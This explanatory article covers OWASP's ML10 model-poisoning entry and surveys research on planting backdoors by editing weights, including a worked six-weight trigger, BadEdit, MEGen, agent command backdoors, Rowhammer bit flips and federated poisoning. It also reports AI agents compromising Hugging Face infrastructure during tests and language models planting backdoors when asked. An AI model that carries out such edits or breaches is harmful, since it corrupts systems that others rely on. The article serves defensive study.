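# OWASP ML10:2023 Model Poisoning: direct tampering with a trained model's parameters

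## What does the OWASP entry on model poisoning say?

ML10:2023 Model Poisoning is the last entry in the Machine Learning Security Top 10, a list of security risks for systems that learn from data. It covers attacks that change the numbers inside a model to make it behave as the attacker wants. The list comes from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, which publishes free guidance on software security. OWASP is a community almost entirely of volunteers, supported by a non-profit foundation. The list follows the format of OWASP's long-running Top 10 of web application risks. Each short entry has a description, advice on prevention, a table of risk factors and at least one example attack.

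Sagar Bhure and Shain Singh contributed the first version. Rob van der Veer joined them as a lead author in v0.3, the draft that OWASP (2023) released for comment. They wrote mainly for developers, application security specialists, and the engineers who build and run machine learning systems.

In July 2026 OWASP still warned on the project's page that the current version of the list "is in draft and is being modified frequently". It also classes the project as an Incubator, its label for early-stage projects. OWASP's work on AI has mostly gone elsewhere. In September 2026 the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) released a new edition of a separate Top 10, for applications built on large language models (the models behind chatbots). That list has a single category for "data and model poisoning", according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* (2026). The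 OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview*, the front page of a much larger OWASP guide, names two flagship AI projects, neither of which is the machine learning list. The Exchange's editors also regard any top 10 as "more for awareness" than for full coverage, and ML10 is best read that way, as a volunteer-written draft that draws attention to a risk.

### Weights, training and backdoors

A machine learning model is a function with adjustable numbers in it. Take one that reads handwritten digits. Its input is the brightness of every pixel in a small image. The model multiplies those values by some of its numbers, adds up the results, passes the sums through further layers of the same kind, and ends with ten scores, one for each digit from 0 to 9. The highest score is its answer. The adjustable numbers are the model's parameters, or weights. (Strictly, a few of them are added instead of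 multiplied, and engineers call those biases, but "weights" can stand for all of them.)

Training sets the weights. They start out more or less random, so the model's first answers are too. A training program then gives the model an image whose digit is already known and measures the error with a formula called the loss function. It calculates which direction of change in each weight would reduce the loss, and moves the weight a little that way. In symbols, w becomes w − η · ∂L/∂w, where L is the loss and η is a small step size. After a great many such steps, the model classifies most digits correctly. Training then stops, and the program saves the weights to a file that any software running the model later loads.

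An attacker can change what a model does either by influencing its training, for instance through the training images, or by editing its saved weights. RAND's *Model Manipulation* compares editing the weights to altering the source code of ordinary software. The comparison is fair for the effect, but a reviewer can't inspect weights the way a programmer reads source code line by line, because a single weight among millions has no meaning to check.

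A planted fault may show on every input, or it may stay hidden until the attacker activates it. A hidden fault is called a backdoor, or trojan, and the pattern or word that activates it is its trigger. The US standards agency NIST defines a *backdoor poisoning attack* in its glossary as one that produces "an adversary-selected behaviour" when an input follows a particular pattern. For example, a digit reader with a backdoor might read every ordinary digit correctly but answer "7" whenever a small bright square appears in the corner of the image. The text of ML10 doesn't use the words "backdoor" or "trigger", though both ideas fit its definition.

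### The entry, part by part

OWASP defines model poisoning as an attacker tampering with a model's parameters so that it will "behave in an undesirable way". This broad definition covers changes to one weight or all of them, made by any means, whether they affect every input or only a chosen few.

Three other entries in the list are closely related to ML10. In ML02, data poisoning, the attacker manipulates the training data. In ML05, model theft, the attacker gains access to the model's parameters and can read them, whereas in ML10 the attacker changes them. ML06 covers supply chain attacks, including those in which an attacker modifies or replaces a model that a system uses. If a company downloads a model with tampered weights, the attack therefore falls under both ML06, which covers how the model reached the company, and ML10, which covers the tampering itself.

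Under prevention, OWASP lists regularisation (a penalty during training, usually on large weights), robust model design, and cryptographic techniques.

OWASP's table of risk factors begins with the possible attackers. They are malicious people or organisations "with knowledge and resources to manipulate deep learning models" (neural networks with many layers), and malicious insiders at the organisation that develops the model. Insiders deserve attention because the attack needs write access to the weights, which some staff have as part of their job.

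OWASP names three weaknesses that attackers can exploit: insufficient access controls on the model's code and parameters, a lack of secure coding practices, and inadequate monitoring and logging of the model's activity. These are ordinary software security weaknesses, and none of them depends on how neural networks work.

OWASP says an attacker can steer the model's predictions towards a desired result, which harms decisions based on those predictions and may damage the organisation's reputation. It also lists the extraction of confidential information from the model as an impact, but does not explain how changing the weights would make this possible. OWASP most likely means that someone who can write to the weights can usually read them too.

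### The scores

OWASP scores the entry on five factors. The last column below gives each factor's lowest and highest scores across the list.

| Factor | ML10 | OWASP's label | Range over the ten entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitability | 5 | Easy | 3 to 5 |
| ML application specific | 4 | none | 4 to 5 |
| ML operations specific | 4 | none | 3 to 4 |
| Detectability | 3 | Moderate | 1 to 5 |
| Technical (in the impact column) | 3 | Moderate | 3 to 5 |

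The draft doesn't define its scoring scale, so readers have to infer it from the labels, remarks in other entries, and the older web list that supplied the format. Exploitability is the clearest score, with 5 meaning easy for the attacker. That seems slightly inconsistent with a threat actor who has "knowledge and resources", unless the score assumes the attacker already has access to the weights.

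A higher detectability score means that something is easier to detect. In the machine learning list, ML07 (an attack through a model that someone trains on one task and then adapts to another) gets 1, "Difficult", and the supply chain attacks of ML06 get 5, "Easy". OWASP's *Top 10 2017 Details About Risk Factors* (2017) uses the same direction, with 3 out of 3 meaning "easy", but the two lists differ in what is being detected. OWASP's *Top 10-2017 Note About Risks* (2017), which describes the method for web applications, treats detectability as a property of the weakness and counts it towards the likelihood of an attack, so a weakness that is easy to find is more dangerous. In the machine learning list, the remarks beside the scores are about noticing the attack, so a high score is good for the defender.

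OWASP gives ML10 a detectability score of 3, with no remark beside it. It rates ML07 as hard to detect because the compromised model's results "may appear to be correct". A model with a backdoor also gives correct results on every input without the trigger, so by that reasoning a backdoor's score should be nearer to 1.

The remaining factors are less clear. In the 2017 web table, "App Specific" was a placeholder because each organisation had to judge its own attackers and business losses. The machine learning list gives the phrase a number but doesn't define it. OWASP justifies the same score of 4 by the harm to the application under ML07 and by the attacker's clear understanding of the project under ML08. "Technical" is also ambiguous. It is in the impact column, and in the web list it measured the severity of the damage, but under ML01 OWASP justifies a 5 by the skill the attack requires.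 ML10's 3 could therefore mean moderate damage or moderate skill.

All five numbers are also identical to those of ML09, the output integrity attack, in which the attacker alters the model's answers on their way to the user. No other entry has a 4 for operations or a 3 for the technical factor. OWASP doesn't explain the match. The two attacks need different access and leave different traces, so separate assessments would probably not have agreed on every factor.

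In a note under the table, OWASP calls the chart "only a sample" for the scenario that follows and leaves the real assessment to whoever runs the system, so none of this would matter much to a reader who heeds the note. The web list averaged prevalence, detectability and exploitability, then multiplied the average by technical impact to get a total. The machine learning list has no figure for prevalence and no total, so its scores do not explain why model poisoning comes tenth.

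### The cheque scenario

In the scenario, a bank uses a model to read the handwritten characters on cheques so that it can clear them automatically. An attacker changes the model's parameters so that the model reads "5" as "2", and the bank processes the wrong amounts. The attacker then submits forged cheques, which the model accepts as valid, and the bank loses a good deal of money.

The example illustrates the risk well enough, since a small change to a file nobody looks at can misdirect money, but its details are weaker. A cheque for 500 would clear as 200, which helps the person who wrote it and cheats the person who deposits it. The role of the forged cheques is less clear, because a model that reads characters doesn't check whether a cheque is genuine. The fault would also be easy to notice. If the bank tested the altered model on equal numbers of each digit, every 5 would be misread,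 and accuracy would fall by about ten percentage points. An attacker who wanted to go unnoticed would need a trigger, which OWASP's example lacks.

OWASP also uses the word "parameters" in two senses. It first means features of the handwriting ("size, shape, slant, and spacing"), and in the next paragraph it means the numbers in the model that an attacker might modify. Only the second sense matches the definition at the top of the entry.

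In OWASP's scenario, the attacker can either alter the training images or edit the trained model's parameters directly. This matters for the scope of ML10 because the first route is data poisoning, which already has its own entry.

### From "Neural Net Reprogramming" to "Model Poisoning"

The overlap goes back to an earlier draft, in which ML10 was titled "Neural Net Reprogramming". In February 2023 Rob van der Veer, who had founded the AI Exchange the year before, posted eight remarks on the list, mostly about its terminology, in the project's Slack channel. A project member with the username shsingh copied them into a GitHub issue titled *fix* for the team to work through.

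Van der Veer's eighth remark was about ML10. He pointed out that changing parameters "will work on any type of algorithm", so the title should not single out neural networks. For example, an attacker can also change the weights of a linear model that scores loan applications. Van der Veer also noticed that the description mentioned changes to the training data, and suggested leaving this out "to avoid confusion with data poisoning".

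The old title had another problem, which his review did not raise. Researchers already used "adversarial reprogramming" for something close to the opposite of ML10's direct tampering with parameters. Englert and Lazić explain in *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* that it means feeding a neural network specially crafted inputs so that it does a new job, "without modifying its weights".

The old title remained in use for some months. *Reviewing the OWASP Machine Learning Top 10 Risks* (2023), an August article by the journalist Bill Doerrfeld in Security Boulevard, still listed "Neural Net Reprogramming" and described both routes, through changed training images and through modified parameters. By v0.3 the title was "Model Poisoning". That version also included some of van der Veer's other suggestions, including renaming ML01 from "Adversarial Attack" to "Input Manipulation Attack".

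His remark about training data changed only part of the entry. The one-sentence definition in v0.3 covers only parameters, but the cheque scenario still includes altered training images. Other remnants of the old draft also remain, such as a model that ends up "reprogrammed" and threat actors who work only on deep learning. If an attacker altered a bank's training images, the bank would file the incident under ML02 according to the definition, but could just as well choose ML10 based on the scenario.

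## How can editing a trained model's weights plant a chosen behaviour?

Editing a digit reader to misread every 5, as in OWASP's cheque scenario, lowers its accuracy by about ten percentage points, so an ordinary test reveals the edit. A backdoor avoids this loss because it changes the model's output only when the input contains a trigger, and an ordinary test set contains no triggers.

### A backdoor made of six numbers

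Each layer of a digit reader consists of units, and each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. The unit passes on the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Trained networks usually have some units that contribute very little to any answer. For simplicity, suppose one unit is idle, with all its weights at zero.

The attacker chooses four corner pixels as the trigger. Each pixel x is either 0 (dark) or 1 (lit). The attacker then sets the idle unit's weights so that it computes

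max(0, x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 − 3.5)

The unit outputs 0.5 when all four pixels are lit, but 0 when only three are lit, because the total is then −0.5. The attacker also gives the connection from this unit to the score for "2" a weight of 20, so the trigger adds 20 × 0.5 = 10 to that score.

For example, the model might score an image of a 5 at 8 for "5" and 3 for "2", and so answer "5". Adding the trigger raises the score for "2" to 13 and leaves the score for "5" at 8, so the model answers "2".

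The attacker has set six numbers: four input weights of 1, the constant −3.5 and the output weight of 20. Any image without all four corners lit gets the same scores as before, so clean accuracy (the share of ordinary inputs that the model gets right) doesn't change. At OWASP's bank, the attacker could add the marks to a few cheques, and other people's cheques would still clear correctly.

The attack can still fail on some images. If the model gives "5" a score of 15, a score of 13 for "2" is too low to change the output. Researchers therefore report an attack success rate, the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the attacker's chosen output.

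*Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (Wang, Lu and Li, 2026) reports planting a backdoor in a working digit reader by changing only six parameters.

### Image classifiers

Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) applied the same principle to full-sized image classifiers in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. They first showed that a single unit can compute "and", "or" or "not". The unit in the example above computes "and" over four pixels. An attacker can therefore, in principle, combine units to build any rule. The difficulty in a trained network is doing this without impairing the network's existing behaviour.

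The researchers looked for units that the network hardly uses by switching off one unit at a time and measuring accuracy on about 100 images. From the units that could be switched off without hurting accuracy, they kept those whose activations already differed somewhat between images with and without the trigger. They increased the incoming weights of these units until the two sets of activations barely overlapped, then increased the weights connecting the units to the target class's score.

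Most image models begin with convolutional layers, which slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the image and produce high values wherever the image resembles a filter. The researchers replaced a few little-used filters with copies of the trigger pattern. For the deeper networks, they also adjusted the trigger to suit each one.

Tests of the method covered four datasets (handwritten digits, house numbers, small colour photographs and the faces of public figures) and four network architectures. Attack success was at least 96%, and clean accuracy fell by about three percentage points or less. On handwritten digits with a small square as the trigger, accuracy fell from 97% to 95%, and the model gave the attacker's answer for every triggered image. A bank that had recorded the original 97% could see that drop, but it is much less alarming than a drop of ten points. The edits took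 a few minutes on the simpler networks and about an hour on the face recogniser. They required 50 to 250 sample images but no access to the training data.

The 96% figure covers only the trigger and network combinations that the researchers reported. They left out some others, either because the trigger didn't suit the images or because both their attack and ordinary data poisoning had failed.

Garg, Goel and Kumar (2020) had earlier used an optimiser to find the weight changes, in *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?*. They continued training a trained model on data in which every example also appeared with the trigger and the attacker's label. After each step, they pulled every weight back to within a fixed distance of its original value. With a limit of 0.01 per weight, attack success was between 92% and 100% on three text classification datasets. Accuracy on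 film reviews fell by three to four points at that limit, but by only about one point when they allowed changes of up to 0.1. The method belongs partly under data poisoning because it trains on examples with the trigger, but it shows that a model with a backdoor can have weights very close to those of the clean original.

### Language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, scoring every token in its vocabulary at each step. An attacker therefore usually wants the model to produce a particular piece of text rather than a particular class. Several attacks on these models borrow from model editing, a technique researchers developed to correct facts in a trained model without retraining it.

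Model editing treats part of each layer as a store of associations. When the model processes "The CEO of Apple is", the layer represents "CEO of Apple" as a list of numbers k, called the key. A matrix of weights W turns the key into another list, the value v = Wk, which pushes the model towards "Tim Cook". To change the answer, an editor calculates a new value v′ that would lead to a different name, and then alters W so that the same key produces it. The simplest such change is

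W′ = W + (v′ − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v′. For a key at right angles to k, the added term is zero, so the old association is unchanged. Real keys overlap to some degree, so practical methods choose a change that alters the outputs for the model's commonly used keys as little as possible.

Li, Li and colleagues (2024) were the first, in *BadEdit*, to treat a backdoor as an association of this kind, with the trigger as the key and the attacker's output as the value. A trigger has to work in any sentence, but its key varies with the words around it, so they computed keys from 15 example texts and edited three neighbouring layers. They also included the same texts without the trigger to protect the model's normal answers.

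The targets were GPT-2-XL, with 1.5 billion weights, and GPT-J, with 6 billion. The attack succeeded 96% to 100% of the time on four tasks when the prompt contained no worked examples, and accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by less than one percentage point. The edit to GPT-2-XL took two minutes and changed about 2% of its weights. Both models are old and fairly weak. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-2-XL labelled only 58% of film reviews correctly, where guessing would get about half, so it had little accuracy to lose. With examples, it scored 86% both before and after the edit, which is a better test of whether the edit harms accuracy.

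*MEGen* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to free-form text in Llama 2 7B chat. When the trigger was present, the edited model could still do the task, such as summarising a news article, while working the attacker's message into its answer. The attack success rate was close to 100% on film reviews, between 92% and 98% on summaries, and between 63% and 94% on factual questions, depending on how many examples were used for the edit. Using more examples didn't reliably raise the success rate. At most 1.4% of inputs without the trigger set off the behaviour.

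In November 2026 several papers applied weight edits to newer models, and some of them returned to changing individual units. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, attacked agents, which are language models connected to software that executes the commands they write. Their method closely resembles the digit example. They found units in the last feed-forward layer whose removal barely changes the model's predictions, and assigned each one a single token of the attacker's command. The first unit switches on when the trigger is present and raises the score of the command's opening token. The next switches on when the trigger and that opening token are both present, and so on to the end of the command. A seven-token command therefore needs about seven units. A command that short can do serious damage by downloading and running a longer program with all of the agent's permissions.

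Zeng and colleagues edited seven of the layer's more than 12,000 units in Nemotron-Terminal-8B, using 23 recorded sessions as examples. The model then predicted the full command in 98.8% of test sessions with the trigger and in none of those without it. The attack succeeded less often on Qwen3.6-27B, at 51% with 23 examples and 84% with about 2,400. On a benchmark of 88 terminal tasks, the edited Qwen completed 37 and the original 41, but each model had only one attempt per task, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

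The attack might succeed less often against a running agent than in these tests. For the main results, the researchers replayed recorded sessions and checked whether the model predicted each token of a harmless test command, given the correct tokens before it. Agent programs also differ in the format they require for commands. A single edit to Qwen that had to work across formats had a success rate of 75% for one agent program, 26% for another and 40% for a third whose format was not in the training examples.

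Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code discovered the core idea of that attack on its own. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could carry out the whole attack. They gave DeepSeek Flash a plain-language description of the backdoor and several hundred labelled reviews, but no training tools and no hint about which layer to edit. The backdoor had to make a small language model label positive reviews as negative whenever the symbol § followed the word "Sentiment:". Over 18 runs on three models of roughly 1 to 3 billion weights, the average attack success rate was 99.2%, and accuracy on clean inputs barely changed. Near misses of the trigger, such as a doubled symbol, caused a few extra errors. One edit to Llama-3.2-1B changed a single unit, which amounts to 6,144 of the model's more than one billion weights.

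The average run took 16.5 minutes and cost $1.74. These figures support OWASP's top score for exploitability, provided the attacker can already write to the weights.

A method that works on one model may fail on another. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, used gradients, which also guide training, to choose which weights to alter. Changing about 0.0002% of Phi-2's parameters made it print a fixed word after a trigger. But results varied across the study's 18 models, and a run on Qwen3-8B made almost no progress. The evidence that the Phi-2 edit had no side effects is also weak, because Tanveer compared the model's ordinary predictions on only eight prompts.

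### How could an attacker reach the weights?

All of these attacks require a way to change the weights, which the researchers had because they worked on their own copies. The success rates therefore measure how often the attacks work once an attacker can change the weights, and don't measure how often attackers gain that ability.

OWASP lists insiders among the possible attackers. Zeng and colleagues raise this concern about companies that keep their models private, where an employee could alter the weights before deployment. Editing the weights takes far less computing power than training a model, so the insider wouldn't have to request a large cluster of machines.

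Garg and colleagues describe an outside attacker who downloads a public model, adds a backdoor, and then hacks the original site to replace the clean copy. Large model stores can be breached. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents compromised parts of the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, a popular public model repository, during internal security tests with some safeguards turned off. Zeng and colleagues, who recount the incident from OpenAI's report, do not mention any altered models.

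It may be easier to upload a tampered model openly and wait for people to download it. In *PoisonGPT* (2023), Huynh and Hardouin used model editing to make GPT-J-6B answer that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon. They uploaded the result to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", one letter short of EleutherAI, the group that made the original. The question itself was the trigger. The edited model's accuracy on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language, differed from the original's by only 0.1%. This is weak evidence of stealth, because a test about toxic language is unlikely to detect a false claim about the moon landing, while a test that included the question would have detected it.

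A security company put PoisonGPT on a public site as a demonstration, and also announced a product for tracing where models come from. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the page carried a warning that it was not the real EleutherAI and was only for research, but it didn't disclose the false fact. Hugging Face disabled the repository after the company said publicly that the model was malicious.

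The misspelt name relied on a user's mistake, since only EleutherAI's administrators can upload to its official page. Zeng and colleagues point out that people often download a compressed, fine-tuned (further trained) or merged version of a model instead of the original release. An attacker could offer a useful version of this kind with a backdoor in it, without impersonating anyone.

The last route is to change weights in the computer's memory while the model is running. Memory chips store bits as electrical charge in rows of cells, and a program that accesses one row very rapidly can disturb neighbouring rows and flip some of their bits. This attack, known as Rowhammer, can change a weight without altering the saved file, though the change disappears when the software reloads the model. In the common 16-bit number format, flipping just the highest bit of the exponent turns a weight of 0.5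 into 32,768.

*TBT* (2019) introduced a trojan that an attacker could insert into a deployed model with several bit flips. Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, objected that such work relied on software simulations and was often unrealistic on hardware. They carried out what they describe as the first complete backdoor attack of this type on a real machine. The attack is difficult in practice because it requires flipping particular bits, and the chip determines which bits can flip. *ROBBIN* (2026) reports that only 0.05% of memory cells are vulnerable and that their positions differ from chip to chip, so a backdoor designed for one device may fail on another.

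Most large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own type of memory. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) produced the first Rowhammer flips on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000. A single flipped bit cut the accuracy of five image models by 56% to 80%. The attack damaged the models but did not plant a chosen behaviour, and an ordinary accuracy test would reveal the damage. It assumed that the attacker shared the GPU with the victim and that the memory's error correction was off.

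Error correction no longer reliably blocks bit-flip attacks. In *GPUThor* (September 2026), Lin, Qu and colleagues produced up to 23,500 times as many flips per gigabyte as *GPUHammer*. With error correction on, they could crash an A6000 about once an hour and gain administrator-level control of the system. An attacker with that much control could overwrite the weights directly instead of flipping particular bits. Hitting the right bits remains a problem for a backdoor made from flips alone, because even on the most vulnerable card only about one bit in 23,000 flipped.

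## How does model poisoning differ from data poisoning?

An attacker who can't reach a model's weights may still be able to tamper with its training data. This is data poisoning, entry ML02 in OWASP's *Machine Learning Security Top 10* (2023). OWASP defines it in almost the same words as model poisoning, but with the training data in place of the parameters.

OWASP's first example of data poisoning is a spam filter. The attacker gets wrongly labelled emails into the training set, perhaps by hacking the storage system or bribing the people who label the emails. The developer's own training program then adjusts the weights to fit the false labels. The attacker never edits the model directly and may know nothing about its design.

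### ML02's eight mitigations

OWASP lists eight mitigations for data poisoning and three for model poisoning. Six of the eight protect the training data. Developers should validate the data and have several people label it, store it securely, keep it separate from production data, limit who can access it, audit it for tampering, and watch for anomalies such as a sudden change in the labels. These measures would not reveal an edit to a finished model, because the attacker would not have changed the data.

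OWASP also recommends model validation, which means testing the model on examples not used to train it. This can catch poisoning that makes the model worse in general, but it is much weaker against a backdoor.

The remaining mitigation is an ensemble, a group of models trained on different parts of the data. Suppose a bank splits its images into 50 separate sets, trains one digit-reading model on each, and takes the majority vote. On one cheque, 40 models vote "5" and ten vote "2". Each poisoned image belongs to only one set, so it can change at most one vote. The attacker would need to change 15 votes to force a tie, so 14 poisoned images can't alter this answer, whatever they contain.

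*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's catalogue of attacks and defences, lists methods of this kind among the "certified defenses", which come with a mathematical guarantee. The guarantee covers only small attacks and requires sets that don't overlap, a condition OWASP doesn't mention. It also gives little protection against model poisoning, because an attacker who can overwrite one of the bank's 50 weight files can probably overwrite the others too.

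### The two entries compared

OWASP supplies the scores in this table. The rows on timing and evidence follow from how the attacks work.

| | Data poisoning (ML02) | Model poisoning (ML10) |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker alters | Training examples or their labels | The model's weights |
| When | Before or during training | Usually after training |
| Access needed | Write access to the data or to one of its sources | Write access to the weights |
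| Evidence left | Bad examples, if the developer kept the training set | A difference from the approved weights, if the developer kept a copy or checksum |
| Exploitability | 3 (Moderate) | 5 (Easy) |
| Detectability (higher is easier) | 2 (Difficult) | 3 (Moderate) |
| Technical (impact column) | 4 (Moderate) | 3 (Moderate) |

The detectability scores are in a plausible order. The OWASP AI Exchange's *Development-time threats* advises developers to record a checksum of the approved weights after training and compare it before deployment. A checksum is a short value calculated from a file, and a good one changes if anyone alters the file. This check can reveal edits made after the checksum was recorded but not data poisoning, because the approved weights already contain that fault.

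The exploitability scores are harder to defend. Many large training sets are lists of web addresses, and Vassilev and colleagues point out that an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains and replace their content. This requires no break-in, whereas changing a private company's weights requires a break-in or an insider. The real incidents that Vassilev and colleagues describe were also attacks on training data. In one, attackers sent millions of emails to confuse Gmail's spam filter, which kept learning from new messages.

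### One backdoor, planted both ways

Both attacks result in altered weights, and both can plant the same backdoor. Wang and colleagues, whose six-parameter edit to a digit reader was described earlier, tested both attacks on the same models.

Their study builds on *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026). "Weight-space programming" means having a language model reason about another network's weights and rewrite them, without a training loop. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to improve Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that often gets stuck repeating itself. Astra found the cause and edited 0.016% of the weights, and the model's score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

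In *Weight-Space Programming*, Maier (2026) sorted these experiments by the strength of their evidence. The Qwen repair is among the well-measured ones, although the edit removed an obstacle rather than adding mathematical ability. There is weaker evidence that Astra can tell what a network does by reading its weights, including just four correct answers about which game a network plays. Maier is more impressed by Astra's ability to turn a procedure it has designed into working weights. Planting a backdoor takes much the same skill, since the attacker wants to add a simple rule to a network.

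Wang and colleagues gave Astra each target's weights and a plain-language description of the backdoor. Astra had no examples of the task, couldn't run the target model and couldn't compute gradients. The researchers tested the edited model only after Astra had finished, and gave Astra no feedback. For the data poisoning route, they trained the same clean models further on poisoned data. For the two image models, they poisoned 5% of the training images.

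The trigger for the image models was a small white square in the bottom right corner of the image. It was meant to make a small digit-recognition network answer "0" and ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, answer "airplane". The third target was Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model that Wang and colleagues had fine-tuned to sort news articles into four categories. Its trigger was a particular word at the end of an article, which was meant to make it answer "Sports".

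| Target | Route | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy, before and after | Weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit network | Astra's edit | 100% | 94.99%, 94.99% | 6 |
| Digit network | Poisoned training | 99.82% | 94.99%, 95.19% | 214,748 (91%) |
| ResNet-18 | Astra's edit | 100% | 91.96%, 90.53% | 83,407 (0.75%) |
| ResNet-18 | Poisoned training | 94.58% | 91.96%, 90.67% | about 11.18 million (nearly all) |
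| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Astra's edit | 100% | 94.79%, 94.50% | 119,300 (0.02%) |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Poisoned training | 100% | 94.79%, 94.02% | about 493 million (99.84%) |

For each target, the two backdoored versions differ in clean accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Someone who could only query a model would have little evidence of which attack had produced it. The poisoned digit network scored slightly higher than the clean one, so it would have passed OWASP's model validation.

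In this case, an investigator who has the original weights can tell the two routes apart by counting how many weights changed. A handful of changed weights is good evidence of a direct edit. The count can't separate poisoned training from honest training, though, because both change nearly every weight. When Wang and colleagues first trained the digit network on clean data, 212,248 weights changed, almost as many as in the poisoned run.

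Astra was the only one of five language models to succeed on all three targets. The other four also planted the backdoor in the digit network, and three of them planted it in ResNet-18, sometimes with a large loss of clean accuracy. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's edit cut ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 92% to 69%. On Qwen, none of the four got an attack success rate above 3.5%. DeepSeek Flash did far better in Liu and colleagues' study, where it had labelled reviews to work from. Such examples probably help a weaker editor a lot, though the two studies also used different triggers and targets.

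The target models are small. The largest has about half a billion weights, and it only had to choose between four labels, not write text. Each backdoor had one fixed trigger in one fixed place, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the trigger word might work differently in the middle of an article. The 100% figures also don't measure how often a request to Astra produces a working backdoor. Wang and colleagues couldn't calculate that rate, or say how often the language models refused, because they didn't have complete records of the attempts.

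### Borderline cases

In Wang and colleagues' experiment it is clear who did what. Other attacks are harder to file under one entry.

Suppose an attacker copies the bank's digit reader, fine-tunes it on images with a trigger and false labels, and puts the altered model back. The attacker used poisoned data, but the bank's own training set is still clean. Vassilev and colleagues class a similar attack, TrojNN, as model poisoning. TrojNN derives a trigger from a trained network, then retrains the network on outside data containing that trigger. Slipping the same images into the bank's training set would instead be data poisoning. A sensible rule is to classify an attack by what the attacker tampered with, regardless of the technique.

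The rule is less helpful when a company lets customers fine-tune its model over the internet. These customers supply only data, but Vassilev and colleagues list public fine-tuning services as one way to gain control of a model's parameters.

A compromised pre-trained model can fall under four OWASP entries, depending on how it was compromised and used. Downloading a model with edited weights falls under ML06 (AI supply chain attacks) and ML10 (model poisoning). If someone poisoned the supplier's training data instead, ML02 (data poisoning) replaces ML10. If the company that downloaded the model then adapts it to a new task, ML07 (transfer learning attack) also applies. In OWASP's example of ML07, a security firm's face recognition system inherits what an attacker's model learned from manipulated images.

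The company usually can't audit the supplier's training data, so it can't use most of ML02's advice. Adapting the model may not remove the fault. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors in pre-trained models survived fine-tuning or additional safety training.

An attacker can also interfere with training itself, without changing the data or the finished weights. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each training step. In the Dropout Attack, the attacker manipulates that choice to make the model worse at recognising particular classes. Vassilev and colleagues call this supply chain model poisoning. In OWASP's list it fits ML06 best, at least when the attacker has modified a software library that the developer uses.

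Federated learning blurs the boundary most. Many participants, such as phones or hospitals, train one model together without pooling their data. A server sends out the current weights w, and each participant trains the model on its own data and returns the resulting changes, Δ. With n participants, a simple server averages the changes and adds them to the weights:

w′ = w + (Δ1 + Δ2 + … + Δn) / n

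A malicious participant can poison its own data and then train as instructed, which is data poisoning. It can also skip the training and make up the changes it returns. Suppose there are ten participants and a weight is currently 0.5. An attacker who wants to raise it to 0.8 can return a change of +3, which averaging reduces to +0.3. The honest participants' changes will move the result a little, but the attacker can nearly choose the weight without write access to the server.

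The server receives only a list of numbers either way. Its operator can't inspect the participants' data, so the practical defence is to leave suspicious changes out of the average. Vassilev and colleagues report that determined attackers can get around such filters, but that most backdoors planted this way fade unless the malicious participants keep taking part.

Vassilev and colleagues classify malicious updates as model poisoning and note that most model poisoning attacks are designed for federated learning. Readers who search for ML10's title, "model poisoning", will therefore find many papers on federated learning, which OWASP's entry never mentions.

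### Other meanings of "model poisoning"

Frameworks also define model poisoning differently. Vassilev and colleagues define it by the attacker's control over the model's parameters, which is close to ML10, and describe it as an attempt to "directly modify the trained ML model". But their glossary defines poisoning in general as interference during the training stage, which, read strictly, excludes an edit to a model already in use.

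The OWASP AI Exchange uses "poisoning" for manipulation of data, code, configuration or parameters. It divides model poisoning by where it happens into attacks in the development environment, attacks through the supply chain, and "direct runtime model poisoning", which it lists under *Runtime conventional security threats*. If the cheque fraudster edited the weights on the bank's live system, that would be direct runtime model poisoning.

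OWASP's list for large language model applications puts data poisoning and model poisoning in a single category, which was LLM04 in the 2025 edition.

The EU AI Act has a narrower definition. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have measures, where appropriate, against manipulation of the training data ("data poisoning") and of "pre-trained components used in training" ("model poisoning"). A tampered model that a bank downloads and then fine-tunes fits that wording. An edit to the bank's finished model fits less well, although the article also requires resilience against outsiders who try to alter a system's outputs by exploiting its vulnerabilities. In a February 2026 post about detecting backdoors, Microsoft used "model poisoning" for backdoors that an attacker inserts during training, which OWASP would often call data poisoning.

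### One entry or two?

The main argument for separate entries is that the defences differ. Checking labels won't help a bank if someone has edited its model's weights. A checksum can detect the edit, but it won't help if the bank trained the model on bad images. The repairs also differ, because the bank can undo a direct edit by restoring an earlier copy of the weights, whereas data poisoning affects every copy since training, so the bank has to find the bad images and train again. Vassilev and colleagues describe poison forensics, which traces a poisoning attack back to the training examples responsible, but there would be no such examples after a direct edit.

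One argument for a single entry is that a victim, such as a bank, may know only that its model misbehaves, and Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the misbehaviour won't show which attack caused it. Another is that some defences apply to both attacks. For backdoors planted by model poisoning, Vassilev and colleagues refer readers to the methods of inspecting a finished model that they describe for data poisoning.

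Separate entries for data poisoning and model poisoning are more useful to the list's intended readers, developers, because they have to decide what to protect before anything goes wrong. The split would work better if OWASP removed the altered training images from ML10's cheque scenario, in line with van der Veer's advice.

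## Would the listed mitigations stop an attacker who edits weights?

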